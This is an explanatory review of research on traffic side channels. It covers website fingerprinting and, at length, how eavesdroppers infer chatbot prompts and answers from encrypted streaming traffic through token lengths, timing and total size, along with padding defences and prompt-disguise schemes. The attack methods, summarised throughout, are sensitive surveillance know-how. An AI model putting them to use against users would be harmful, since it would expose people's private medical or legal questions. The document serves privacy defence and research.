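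More recently, Mitseva and Panchenko (2024), in *Stop, Don't Click Here Anymore*, applied a related idea to anonymity networks such as Tor, recognising a site by combining several of its pages. In both cases, the observer can study the site beforehand. Nobody publishes a similar map of the questions people ask a chatbot, so an observer would have to estimate which questions tend to follow one another.

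Miller and colleagues also tested defences. Padding each packet to a power of two reduced the accuracy of their attack from 89% to 59%. Padding whole bursts reduced it to 27% and added only 9% to the traffic. A burst often contains an entire reply, so padding it hides some information that padding individual packets leaves visible. But 27% accuracy among roughly 500 pages is still more than 100 times better than guessing, and padding bursts doesn't change their number or order.

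### How much accuracy survives outside the laboratory

Most of these figures come from tests in which automated browsers loaded a fixed list of pages. Juarez and colleagues argued in 2014 that such tests gave the observer unrealistic advantages. The user visited only known pages, used one tab, ran no other program that sent traffic, and had the same browser version as the observer, whose training data was recent. When they changed conditions such as location, browser version and browsing habits, some of the changes reduced accuracy by up to 70%.

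Minor changes to a page can upset a classifier. Visits to Google's German home page were clearly larger when it showed a special drawing for Valentine's Day in 2014. The English version of ask.com was about five times the size of the German one, and over Tor the language depends on the exit relay. Many laboratory tests also used only home pages. In browsing records from 80 paid volunteers, home pages of the 10,000 most popular sites made up 6.33% of the total, while other pages on those sites made up 68.01%.

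Siby and colleagues' attack on encrypted DNS was less accurate in an open world, where people also visit sites the observer isn't targeting. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 when both are perfect, fell from 0.90 in the closed world to about 0.7. In Shadbeh and colleagues' test, including 20,000 background visits in the training data reduced the false-alarm rate to about 0.2% at 90% recall. About 80% of alarms were then correct with 100 background visits for each targeted one, but at the same rates only about 31% would be correct with 1,000. These figures are for single visits. Tor users normally keep the same guard relay for months, so its operator could wait for a second alarm about the same user. Shadbeh and colleagues couldn't study this in real users because they had removed the identifiers they would have needed.

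**Several tabs.** An internet provider sees the traffic of all open tabs mixed together. A guard's operator can often separate it, because Tor Browser normally gives each site its own circuit, or path through the relays. When Shadbeh and colleagues stopped using the circuit numbers, Deep Fingerprinting's F1 score fell only from 0.939 to 0.920. The drop might be larger for real users, because the study's automated browsers did not imitate people who open several pages at once. In *Beyond a Single Perspective*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested attacks under several difficult conditions, including multiple tabs and changing traffic. They concluded that current attacks are hard to use directly in practice, since real networks often combine these difficulties.

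Websites change, so a classifier trained on old versions gradually stops recognising them. Shadbeh and colleagues measured this decline over six months, using ten background visits for each visit to a targeted site.

| Age of training data | Deep Fingerprinting: precision | Deep Fingerprinting: recall | Robust Fingerprinting: precision | Robust Fingerprinting: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 98.5% | 95.0% | 98.9% | 95.5% |
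| 2 months | 91.0% | 80.5% | 94.1% | 87.5% |
| 6 months | 83.6% | 58.0% | 85.7% | 67.3% |

Recall fell much further than precision, so an observer with old data misses many visits but can still trust most alarms at this ratio. Researchers who consider the threat serious reply that the observer can collect new data. Deep Fingerprinting reached 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% with 70 training visits per page. For 103 pages that is 7,210 visits, which a few automated browsers can make. For encrypted DNS, Siby and colleagues estimated that a university research group would need to collect new data at least once a month for the best results.

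Observers did worse in tests on genuine traffic. Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, trained a classifier at a Tor exit relay, where an observer can see the name of each site that real users visit. They updated it continuously, so outdated training data was less of a problem. Accuracy was above 95% when they monitored five popular sites, but below 80% for 25 sites and below 60% for 100. They concluded that attacks on more than a small set of sites are probably infeasible in the real world.

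A later collection of genuine traffic suggests why the task is hard. *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024) presents GTT23, a record of 13.9 million Tor circuits to 1.1 million website domains and other internet services, collected over 13 weeks in 2023. About 80% of the domains appeared only once. The median circuit carried 25 cells, far too few for a typical web page. For most domains that appeared more than once, the standard deviation of the traffic's length exceeded its average. The paper also compares GTT23 with two artificial datasets designed to represent whole websites. The median domain was 8 times as common in one, and 20 times as common in the other, as in GTT23, so these datasets make it look much easier to keep precision high.

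Shadbeh and colleagues reply that Cherubin and colleagues made the attack weaker than it needed to be. Cherubin and colleagues' classifier was trained on traffic at the exit but tested on traffic at the guard, where the timing and order of the cells can differ. It also treated all pages of a site as one class, and some sites had as few as ten training examples. An observer can avoid all three problems by visiting the exact pages of interest and recording the traffic near the guard. Shadbeh and colleagues could not measure which problem mattered most, but they point out that Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024), in *Repositioning Real-World Website Fingerprinting on Tor*, adjusted the exit traffic to resemble guard traffic and still got a median F1 score of only 0.35. That suggests the labels or the lack of examples weakened the attack more than the difference between exit and guard traffic did.

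The reply is convincing for an observer looking for a short list of particular pages, but weaker for one who wants to know every site a person visits. Shadbeh and colleagues used real background traffic, but automated browsers made all the visits that the classifiers had to find, and each visit was a clean load of a page in the training data. Real users also visit pages outside the training data, move on before a page has finished loading, and see content that changes. Shadbeh and colleagues acknowledge that testing real visits is the next step, but argue that many sensitive pages, such as guides for protesters, are static and therefore easy to imitate in training.

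The number of people the observer targets also matters. Juarez and colleagues noted that someone who targets a single user can copy that user's setup, whereas an internet provider watching thousands of customers would have to use one classifier for many different setups. In Siby and colleagues' DNS tests, a classifier trained on one browser was almost useless against another. But in the same tests, a second classifier identified the user's DNS software from the encrypted traffic without error. An observer could therefore prepare a classifier for each common setup and choose the right one for each user.

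## What does encrypted chat traffic reveal about one prompt, and does padding stop it?

An observer who wants to recognise a web page can visit it beforehand and record its traffic. This is harder with a chatbot, which often words its answer differently even when the question is the same. But answers to similar questions tend to resemble one another, and streaming gives the observer a long record of packet sizes and the gaps between packets to compare. In 2024, three groups of researchers found that a network observer could learn about an answer from its token lengths, the speed at which it arrived or its total length.

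### Token lengths, speed and total length

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) studied services that sent a new message for every token. An observer could find the number of characters in each token by subtracting the constant amount that encryption adds from the size of the message. Some services sent the whole answer so far each time, so the observer had to subtract the size of the previous message instead. For "I have an itchy rash", the observer would get 1, 5, 3, 6, 5, counting the space before a word as part of that word.

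Such a series of lengths fits many sentences. Weiss and colleagues give the example of "She has a ___ and a ___", with a four-letter noun in the first blank and a five-letter noun in the second. They counted at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, which makes nearly 800,000 possible sentences. To narrow the choice, they trained a language model to infer text from the lengths, using sample chats to teach it the chatbot's usual phrasing. The model used each sentence it inferred as context for the next.

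With this method, Weiss and colleagues accurately reconstructed 27% of a chatbot's responses and inferred the topic of 53%. They assumed that the chats were in English and that the service added no padding. Many companies' services, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, leaked token lengths at the time. The method recovers the response and not the prompt, but a response often repeats the question or makes it obvious.

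Even if the lengths were hidden, an observer could still see the timing. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, examined methods that speed up language models. In one such method, speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one step, keeping the draft up to the first mistake. Predictable text therefore arrives in quick bursts, and harder text arrives more slowly. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy prompts, such as counting to 100, twice as fast as hard ones.

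Carlini and Nasr used these differences to tell medical questions from programming questions. On systems they ran themselves, accuracy rose as the conversation went on, reaching between 89.5% and 99.8% after eight rounds of simulated chat. On the ChatGPT website, where they also used packet sizes, accuracy was about 80% from a single answer. Guessing between the two topics would be right half the time. They did not test longer chats on the website because the site was difficult to automate. They also recovered secret numbers from prompts, but that attack requires someone who can add text to what the user sends, which a person only watching the network can't do.

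Researchers later tried to identify exact prompts from traffic produced with speculative decoding. Schneier on Security's February 2026 round-up, *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, reprints the abstract of one study, *When Speculation Spills Secrets*. An observer who knew that the user had sent one of 50 prompts could pick the right one more than 75% of the time against each of four decoding methods, compared with 2% by guessing. When the models chose their words more randomly, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6%, depending on the method.

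An observer who knows what a service is for can learn something about an answer even when it is sent in one piece. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) studied translation in *Time Will Tell*. A model takes about the same time to produce each token, so the observer can roughly estimate the number of tokens from the response time. Some languages need more tokens than others for the same amount of text. In Tower, a translation model based on Llama 2, Korean needed about twice as many as the other languages. The observer can therefore guess the language of a translation by comparing the response time with the translation's length.

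Zhang and colleagues also measured how repeated requests help an observer. They assumed the user always translated from English into the same one of ten languages.

| Requests observed | Correct guesses of the language |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% |
| 10 | 66.3% |
| 30 | 76.5% |
| 50 | 82.5% |

These figures are for an observer who knows the exact number of tokens. When Zhang and colleagues estimated that number from response times over the internet, accuracy with 50 requests was about the same, at 83.2%. Repetition helps here because each request is another measurement of the same language, but the subjects of a person's chats are seldom so constant.

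Microsoft advises users who worry about eavesdroppers to turn streaming off where they can. That removes the series of packet sizes and the gaps between packets, but Zhang and colleagues showed that it doesn't hide the total length or the response time. These reveal much more about a service with a single purpose than about a general chatbot, where a long answer might be a recipe or a legal opinion.

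Cache-timing attacks need a different observer. Another customer of the same service sends test prompts and infers from quick replies that someone else has sent similar text. *Mirage* (2026) is a recent defence against these attacks.

### Picking out one question among thousands

McDonald and Bar Or tested whether their attack, Whisper Leak, could tell if a prompt was about one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering. This is an easier task than reconstructing text. They had a language model write 100 phrasings of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and sent each one 100 times. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from the question-and-answer site Quora, once each. They did this with 28 commercially available models and recorded the encrypted answers. They inserted extra spaces at random places in the prompts to prevent the services from reusing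 stored results.

They then trained three kinds of classifier on message sizes, the gaps between messages, or both. They held back 20 of the 100 phrasings for testing, so the classifiers could not succeed just by recognising prompts from the training data. The table shows the best result for seven of the models. The last three columns show the projected precision of the alarms if users asked 10,000 other questions for every one about money laundering.

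| Model | Tokens per message | AUPRC | Precision at 5% recall | Precision at 20% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o (Microsoft Azure) | 1.0 | 90.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
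| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 2.2 | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

McDonald and Bar Or wrote that AUPRC exceeded 98% for 17 of the 28 models, but their detailed results show 13 models at 98.0% or more and 17 above 97%. The classifiers did very well by either count, although high scores were easier to get because nearly half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering. Random guessing would have scored about 50%.

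For most models, the classifiers got nearly all their information from sizes. With Mistral Large, the best classifier scored 100.0% using sizes alone and 64.3% using gaps alone. For the Gemini models, which sent many tokens at once, gaps were slightly more informative than sizes. Sending tokens in large groups seems to have protected Gemini 1.5 Flash, but grouping doesn't fully explain the differences between models. Classifiers scored 99.1% on Qwen2.5 Plus, which grouped its tokens, and only 77.5% on Amazon's Nova Pro, which sent them one by one.

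### How far to trust the 10,000-to-1 projection

For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at 20% recall. At that level, an observer could identify one in five people who ask about money laundering without falsely accusing anyone. McDonald and Bar Or cautioned that they had extrapolated from a much smaller test and that readers should interpret the figures conservatively. Microsoft also notes that the amount and variety of the data limit these estimates.

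The figures themselves show how much this matters. At 50% recall, several models have a projected precision of exactly 10.5%. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision gives the false-alarm rate behind that number:

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 ÷ precision − 1) ÷ N = 0.5 × (1 ÷ 0.105 − 1) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.043%

A precision of 10.5% implies about one false alarm per 2,340 harmless questions. Each test probably used a fifth of the 11,716 Quora questions, or about 2,343, so 10.5% precision likely reflects one false alarm and 100% reflects none. But a classifier that raises no false alarms in 2,343 attempts could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 0.13%, the usual 95% upper limit. At 20% recall, with 10,000 harmless questions for every target question, precision would then be about 1.5%. The test is therefore compatible with anything from about 1.5% precision, or one correct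 alarm in 65, to nearly perfect precision.

McDonald and Bar Or anticipated this objection and argued that consistent results across many models suggest a genuine risk. The consistency is some evidence of that, but all the models answered the same Quora questions, so their agreement would not reveal that the collection lacked some type of harmless question. An observer of a whole network would see questions about tax fraud, banking rules and crime novels far more often than they appeared in the test.

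The target was also narrow. Most of the 100 phrasings ask whether money laundering is illegal, and nearly every answer will begin by saying that it is. Recognising a new phrasing of that question is easier than recognising every question about money laundering. For example, a bank clerk who asks how to report a customer suspected of money laundering would get a very different answer.

Other limits of the study may have made the attack look weaker than it could be. McDonald and Bar Or collected 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o on Azure and found that the classifiers kept improving as the training data grew. They also did not test chats with more than one exchange, which they expected to leak more.

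### What three defences did to the attack

McDonald and Bar Or tested three ways to make the traffic less informative. Random padding adds a random number of characters to each message. Batching holds tokens back and sends them in groups. Packet injection sends fake messages among the real ones. They measured padding on real traffic from Azure and simulated the other two by altering recorded traffic.

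| Defence | Tested on | AUPRC without | AUPRC with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini (Azure) | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching, five tokens at a time | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The reductions are small partly because McDonald and Bar Or chose GPT-4o mini for this summary as an example of a model where the defences worked poorly. Batching removed most of the risk for most models they tried, and they could not explain why GPT-4o mini was different. Packet injection lowered the score for Grok 3 mini from 90.0% to 72.1% when the classifier used sizes alone, but it typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

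Companies adopted random padding as their defence. Cloudflare, which passes traffic between users and many online services, added it to its AI products in March 2024 in response to Weiss and colleagues. After McDonald and Bar Or warned providers in June 2025, OpenAI added random text to its streamed messages in August, and Microsoft did the same on Azure in October. Mistral made a similar change, and xAI also reported a fix. Some other providers declined to act, and several had not replied by November 2025. Microsoft said it had directly verified only its own fix.

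Random padding hides the length of a single token well, but not the length of a long answer. Suppose a service adds a random 0 to 20 characters to every message. A token averages four or five characters, so an observer can learn almost nothing about it from the size of one message. Over 300 messages, however, the variations in padding largely cancel out. The total padding will be within 105 characters of the expected 3,000 about two times in three. The text itself has roughly 1,350 characters, so the observer can often estimate its length to within 8%. As with DNS lookups, padding doesn't change the number of messages or the gaps between them. McDonald and Bar Or thought timing and these cumulative sizes probably explained why the attack still worked.

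Even so, they judged that the remaining risk was probably no longer practical with current techniques, at least for the padding they had tested on Azure. The 92.9% AUPRC is consistent with that judgment because the test contained a far larger share of sensitive prompts than real traffic does. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini on Azure had a similar score, 93.4%, without any padding. The attack's projected precision in that case was 100% at 5% recall, but only 2.3% at 10% recall and 0.4% at 50%. At the two higher recall levels, nearly all the prompts flagged in a search of a whole country's traffic would be false alarms.

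The judgement is less reassuring for a person whom the observer already suspects. If one in 10,000 prompts concerns the sensitive topic, a precision of 0.4% at 50% recall implies a false-alarm rate of about 1.2%. If one in 100 of this person's prompts concerns the topic, nearly 30% of the alarms will be correct at the same recall and false-alarm rate. That figure assumes padded traffic behaves like unpadded traffic with the same score, which nobody has shown. Scores also varied between recordings: the same type of classifier scored 91.3% on unpadded traffic from this model in the main experiment and 97.5% in the later one, a bigger difference than padding made.

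Batching is less effective when an observer can count the tokens in each packet, a weakness Carlini and Nasr had noticed a year earlier. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus sometimes put several tokens into one packet, which disrupted their timing measurements, and they could tell two fixed prompts apart only 60% of the time. But each token came with about 150 bytes of formatting, so the size of a packet showed how many tokens it contained. Once they accounted for this, their accuracy rose to 100%.

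### Where the padding stops

An AI product often involves more than one company, and padding protects only the connections that use it. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorted AI applications into seven deployment scenarios and found full protection in one, the chatbots that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run on their own websites. These chatbots combined tokens into packets of several thousand bytes and padded them, so an observer saw only large, similar packets.

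The other six scenarios left useful patterns in the traffic. DeepSeek's chatbot sent every token separately without padding. Programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software use a model, usually put two or three tokens in each message.

Suppose a legal-advice website buys its answers from a provider that pads its traffic. The padding protects only the connection between the provider and the website's server. The server removes the padding and streams the answer to the visitor, often one token at a time. Popular software for building such sites has no padding feature, so someone on the visitor's Wi-Fi can record an unpadded stream, and the visitor can't easily tell that it is unpadded.

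To measure the difference this makes, Zhang, Wu and colleagues prepared prompts on ten medical and ten legal topics and trained a classifier to recognise the topic from the traffic.

| Service | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's API | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o's API | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| Chatbot built on GPT-4o | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| Chatbot behind a padded service (simulated) | 91.6% | 89.6% |

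Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. GPT-4o's API gave the most protection because it usually put two tokens in each message, but a chatbot built on the same model lost that protection by sending tokens to its users one at a time. The last row is weaker evidence than the others because few companies used this kind of padding, so the team imitated it on their own server.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that, as far as they knew, only Cloudflare claimed to pad API traffic. But McDonald and Bar Or say OpenAI had been doing so since August, and OpenAI's developer documentation describes the feature. The results for GPT-4o's API may therefore no longer apply to developers who leave the padding on.

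### How much text NetEcho recovered

The NetEcho attack tries to reconstruct both the prompt and the answer. The observer first collects example conversations by using the victim's application as an ordinary customer. NetEcho selects the examples whose traffic is most like the victim's, and language models then write text that resembles those examples and fits the observed lengths. Zhang, Wu and colleagues reported that NetEcho recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation.

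That percentage is an average of three similarity scores, which compare characters, words and meaning. It does not mean that 70% of the words were right, and two texts on the same subject can score highly without sharing any private detail. The published results include the scores of the example conversations before NetEcho reconstructed anything, which show how much the reconstruction added. Averaging the three scores over all six experiments gives these figures.

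| Text | Similarity of the examples | Similarity after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Medical prompts | 80% | 83% |
| Medical answers | 57% | 66% |
| Legal prompts | 42% | 53% |
| Legal answers | 63% | 83% |

The medical prompts shared a format in which the user listed symptoms and the model chose a disease from a given list. Any two were therefore much alike, and reconstruction added only three percentage points. The result was strongest for the legal answers, where scores rose from 63% to 83%. The improvement was greatest in the character comparison, which gives higher scores for exact wording.

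Zhang, Wu and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the average similarity of prompt and answer was at least 50%, and 95% of attempts passed. The examples alone averaged 69% for medical conversations and 52% for legal ones, so many attempts would probably have passed without any reconstruction. The success rate therefore reflects how well an observer can recognise the kind of conversation more than how well they can read it. But NetEcho found those examples by their traffic, and learning that someone's symptoms resemble those of a particular disease is already a serious breach of privacy.

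A "conversation" in this study is one prompt and one response. The experiments did not test whether a second question from the same person would help correct the reconstruction of the first. The observer also knew which application and model the person was using and had sample prompts of the right kind. A medical questionnaire fits those assumptions much better than a general chatbot does.

### Recognising the type of task

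In their September 2026 benchmark, Pouryousef and colleagues tested a less specific inference, whether traffic reveals the type of task the user has set. They wrote ten prompts for each of six task categories and sent every prompt 100 times to each of ten models, always in a new session, for a total of 60,000 interactions. They trained a classifier for each model on 48 of the prompts and tested whether it could categorise the other 12.

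The abstract gives an average accuracy of 76.7% over the six categories. The detailed results are lower, at 67.4% using only traffic from the model's responses and 65.1% using traffic in both directions. Pouryousef and colleagues don't explain the difference. All three figures are well above the 16.7% expected from guessing. The classifier most often confused code generation with mathematical reasoning, because both tend to produce long answers in similar steps.

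The test conditions favored the observer. The models ran on the research team's own server, so the recordings lacked much of the delay and interference of the public internet. Pouryousef and colleagues also tested in a closed world and had already divided the traffic into separate interactions, whereas a real observer would have to work out where one answer ends and the next begins. The categories also reveal little that is private, since knowing that someone asked for a summary doesn't tell an observer whether they asked about a symptom.

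The benchmark is more useful for judging padding, because Pouryousef and colleagues removed one type of measurement at a time from the response traffic.

| Measurements used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All response measurements | 67.4% |
| All except packet sizes | 59.0% |
| All except timing | 60.1% |
| Timing only | 55.4% |
| Packet sizes only | 49.1% |

Hiding packet sizes perfectly would lower accuracy by only about eight points in this test, again because the other measurements carry some of the same information. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) describes the same weakness in many traffic defences, which disguise one feature and leave others exposed.

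Pouryousef and colleagues also tried rewording the prompts, which users could do without the provider's help. They added instructions before and after each prompt while keeping its meaning. This cut the classifier's accuracy in recognising which of the ten models had answered from 93.2% to 69.5%. That result does not show that paraphrasing hides a prompt's topic or type of task, and there is little reason to expect it would if the answer still covers the same ground at similar length. The classifier had also learned from the original prompts, and an observer who expected rewording could train on reworded ones.

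### How long an attack keeps working

Classifiers for chat traffic can go out of date, as those for websites do. Carlini and Nasr trained theirs on the first day and tested them for a month. The attack worked about equally well throughout on two Claude models. On GPT-4 Turbo it gradually became less accurate, and on GPT-3.5 it suddenly fell to the level of guessing after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. No one has reported that OpenAI was trying to stop the attack, so ordinary maintenance can sometimes disrupt an attack as much as a deliberate defence would.

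The observer can sign up as a customer and collect new data, but must do so for every service that people use. *Detecting Shadow AI* (November 2026) lists the need for a separately trained model for each provider and a recording point on the user's connection among the main drawbacks of network analysis. An employer or internet provider already has the recording point. Keeping dozens of classifiers up to date is more work, unless the observer has a single target.

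All the Whisper Leak results predate the providers' fixes, and the 2024 studies tested services that have since changed. These results show which kinds of information can leak, but they are a less reliable guide to how much a particular chatbot leaks today.

### What stronger padding would cost

Services could hide much more by sending equal-sized messages at a fixed rate. Carlini and Nasr proposed a version in which the service sends one token per fixed interval. If no token is ready, it sends an empty message, and if several are ready, the extra ones wait. The observer sees the same stream whether the text is easy or hard to predict.

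On the web, this kind of defence has added too much delay and traffic for general use. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) cites the Tamaraw defence, which increased delays on Tor by 78% and traffic by 135%. The paper also argues that a system designed for efficiency can't remove leakage entirely and should aim for the smallest leak its performance requirements allow.

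Chat traffic is easier to smooth out than web traffic because a model produces text at a fairly even pace, while a web page arrives in irregular bursts. Carlini and Nasr calculated that sending a message every 10 milliseconds would cause almost no delay but increase traffic by 50% to 300%, since many messages would be empty. If messages were sent every 80 milliseconds, at least 90% would contain real text and traffic would increase by less than 10%. Each token would arrive 4 to 13 milliseconds late, which a reader would hardly notice. McDonald and Bar Or nevertheless preferred packet injection because it doesn't delay tokens at all.

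A fixed sending rate hides variations in timing within an answer but not the answer's length, because the stream still stops when the answer is finished. To hide the length too, the service would have to pad every answer to the length of the longest. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie estimated the overhead for translation. The Tower model would take 93% longer on average and send 67% more text. Two other models, whose token counts varied less between languages, would take only about 13% longer but send 108% more text. A general chatbot's answers range from one word to several pages, so its overhead would be far higher unless the service padded each answer to one of a few standard lengths. The observer would then still learn which length it had used.

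Asking the model to write a fixed amount adds less overhead but is unreliable. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie tested this on three tasks in which a model sorted text into one of two classes and explained its choice. They chose tasks where the length of the explanation was a particularly strong clue to the class. When they asked for a 60-word explanation, the observer's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 61.9% with GPT-4o, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With Google's Gemma 2, it did not fall at all.

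## How do schemes that disguise a single prompt work?

The provider can read the prompt, so a disguise has to change the text before it leaves the user's device. Researchers have tried replacing sensitive words with placeholders or stand-ins, substituting words that matter less to the task, adding random noise, and sending decoys alongside the real question.

Suppose Nora Lindqvist, who is 46 and has epilepsy, wants to know whether she can drive to work. The table shows what the provider might receive. The examples are invented but follow the rules of schemes described below.

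| Disguise | What the provider might receive |
|---|---|
| None | I'm Nora Lindqvist, 46, and I have epilepsy. Can I drive to work? |
| Placeholders | I'm P1, P2, and I have P3. Can I drive to work? |
| Encrypted stand-ins | I'm Carla Whitmore, 48, and I have epilepsy. Can I drive to work? |
| Word substitution | I'm a teacher, retired, and I have epilepsy. Can I drive to town? |
| Random noise | I'q N%ra Li8dqKist, 4#, aZd I h@ve ep!leps7. CaR I dr9ve t& wo+kB |
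| Decoy in the same prompt | I'm (name removed), 46, and I have epilepsy. Can I drive to work? Separately: I'm 62 and I have asthma. Can I go diving? |
| Decoys shared among users | Can I drive to work with epilepsy? Can I drive to work with asthma? Can I drive to work with diabetes? |

Most of these versions hide the name but leave the illness readable or easy to guess. The version with placeholders hides the illness, but a model that receives it can't give an answer specific to epilepsy and driving.

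### Placeholders and stand-ins

In a placeholder scheme, the user's device keeps a private list of what each placeholder stands for. If P1 stands for Nora, the device replaces P1 with her name in the answer. Deciding which words to hide is the hard part. *PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) weighs what each phrase reveals against how much the rest of the prompt depends on it.

Their software splits the prompt into phrases and gives each one a privacy score. A phrase scores highly if it matches a known pattern, such as an email address, or if hiding it makes a sensitive fact much harder for a small local model to infer. The software then scores the links between phrases by testing how much harder one is to reconstruct when the other is missing. Finally, it looks for the set of phrases that gives the highest value of

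total privacy score of the hidden phrases − λ × total score of the links broken

where a larger λ gives more weight to usefulness.

Gu and colleagues tested PromptGraph on medical exam questions, dialogues to be summarised and programming tasks. Their attacker saw the disguised prompt and the model's reply, and knew how the software worked. The attacker recovered the exact hidden values about 5% of the time and inferred the type or meaning of the sensitive information about 35% of the time. When the software only masked fixed patterns, the attacker inferred the type or meaning 70% of the time.

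It is less clear how much PromptGraph reduces the usefulness of answers, because Gu and colleagues compared it with other disguises and not with undisguised prompts. Llama 3.1 8B answered 24.8% of the disguised medical questions correctly, and two other models answered about 34% correctly. The questions were multiple choice with four or five options, so Llama did about as well as guessing. The models scored higher with PromptGraph than with the other disguises, but that doesn't mean a patient would get a good answer. All the tests used single prompts.

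*Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) uses format-preserving encryption to create realistic stand-ins instead of placeholders. It turns a 16-digit card number into another 16-digit number, or one name into another. The model can then treat the stand-in as it would the original. The device decrypts any stand-in that appears in the answer, so it only has to store a key instead of a growing list of replacements.

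This works well when an answer needs a name or number but doesn't depend on which one. A translator, for example, can leave a name unchanged. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that German translations of disguised text scored almost the same as translations of the original, and that the model answered every question correctly in tests that required looking up facts in supplied documents. They also tested usefulness in longer conversations about finance. However, they explicitly do not cover information a prompt reveals through its context, such as a user's mental health, so Prϵϵmpt would not hide Nora's epilepsy.

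### Words chosen to suit the task

In *Anti-adversarial Learning*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe PromptObfus. The software blanks out names, places and similar details, along with a random share of the remaining words, since these may hint at the same facts. A language model on the device suggests ordinary words to fill each blank, and the software discards any that are too close in meaning to the original. A second local model, standing in for the provider's, estimates how strongly each remaining candidate would affect the result, and the software picks the one with the least effect.

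In one example, PromptObfus changed a description of a 39-year-old driver in Toronto to "a commercial assistant in LA". It doesn't restore the original words afterwards, so it suits tasks like sorting text into categories better than drafting a letter.

Li and colleagues tested it on 400 symptom descriptions that GPT-4 wrote in the voices of fictional patients. The provider's model had to name each patient's disorder, while an attacker tried to infer the patient's location and occupation from the same text. For comparison, they also used Presidio, a Microsoft tool that finds and removes names, places and dates.

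| Version of the text | Location inferred | Occupation inferred | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.75% | 60.25% | 96.9% |
| Presidio | 0.75% | 55.0% | 96.9% |
| PromptObfus, 10% of other words blanked out | 1.5% | 44.5% | 96.4% |
| PromptObfus, 30% of other words blanked out | 1.25% | 34.75% | 91.7% |

Presidio hid locations just as well as PromptObfus and didn't reduce accuracy, so PromptObfus's advantage was in hiding occupations. Even at the stronger setting, the attacker identified about a third of occupations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing among the 20 in the test.

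The last column also measures a privacy loss that Li and colleagues did not count. The provider runs the model that makes the diagnosis, so if 96.4% of the diagnoses are correct, the provider can learn the disorder of 96.4% of the patients. Each test used one description per patient.

### What ε promises

In differential privacy, the number ε sets the limit on how much the provider can learn from a disguised text. Let M be a method that adds random noise, x and x′ any two inputs it might have started with, and y the output that the provider receives. The method is ε-differentially private if, for every such x, x′ and y,

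Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y]

If ε is 0, each output has the same probability whatever the input was, so the provider learns nothing about the input. If ε is 1, an output can be at most about 2.7 times as likely under one input as under another. A provider that first put the chance that a certain input was the real one at 1% could then raise its estimate to at most about 2.7%. If ε is 5.5, an output can be up to 245 times as likely, and the estimate could rise from 1% to 71%.

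The differential privacy guarantee covers a single release of noisy text, and no later analysis of that text alone can weaken it. But the provider may already know a lot from other sources, and the ε values of several prompts add up, so the overall guarantee weakens as the user sends more.

### Noise in every character

Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, apply this idea to each character separately. They use randomised response, a method that sometimes reports the truth and sometimes a random alternative. There are 94 printable characters apart from the space. The software replaces each character in the prompt with one of the other 93 with probability

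γ = 93 ÷ (93 + e^ε)

and otherwise leaves it alone. A character therefore stays the same with probability e^ε ÷ (93 + e^ε) and turns into any particular alternative with probability 1 ÷ (93 + e^ε). The first probability is e^ε times the second, which is exactly what the definition allows.

The provider's model then repairs the text before carrying out the task. Batan Arachchige and colleagues expect it to repair common words, because spelling and context leave few possibilities. Most readers can work out that "Pje2$e c4pq a d&ctBr" means "Please call a doctor". Spelling and context don't narrow down a rare name in the same way. In one of the paper's examples, the model turned a damaged "Harlan" into "Halld".

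They tested the scheme on medical records and on emails from the energy company Enron, counting names, addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers as sensitive. The table shows how many words GPT-4o mini restored exactly in the medical records. The share of characters replaced is calculated from the formula.

| ε per character | Characters replaced | Sensitive words restored | Other words restored |
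|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 50.8% | 0.6% | 17.9% |
| 5.0 | 38.5% | 6.0% | 42.9% |
| 5.5 | 27.5% | 17.9% | 70.0% |
| 6.0 | 18.7% | 33.9% | 83.1% |
| 6.5 | 12.3% | 64.0% | 89.2% |

Batan Arachchige and colleagues recommend an ε of 5.5 for this model. At that setting, summaries of the damaged records were about 80% similar to summaries of the originals. The share of sensitive words restored more than triples when ε rises by one. They also advise choosing ε with a strong model in mind, since a better model may restore more from the same text.

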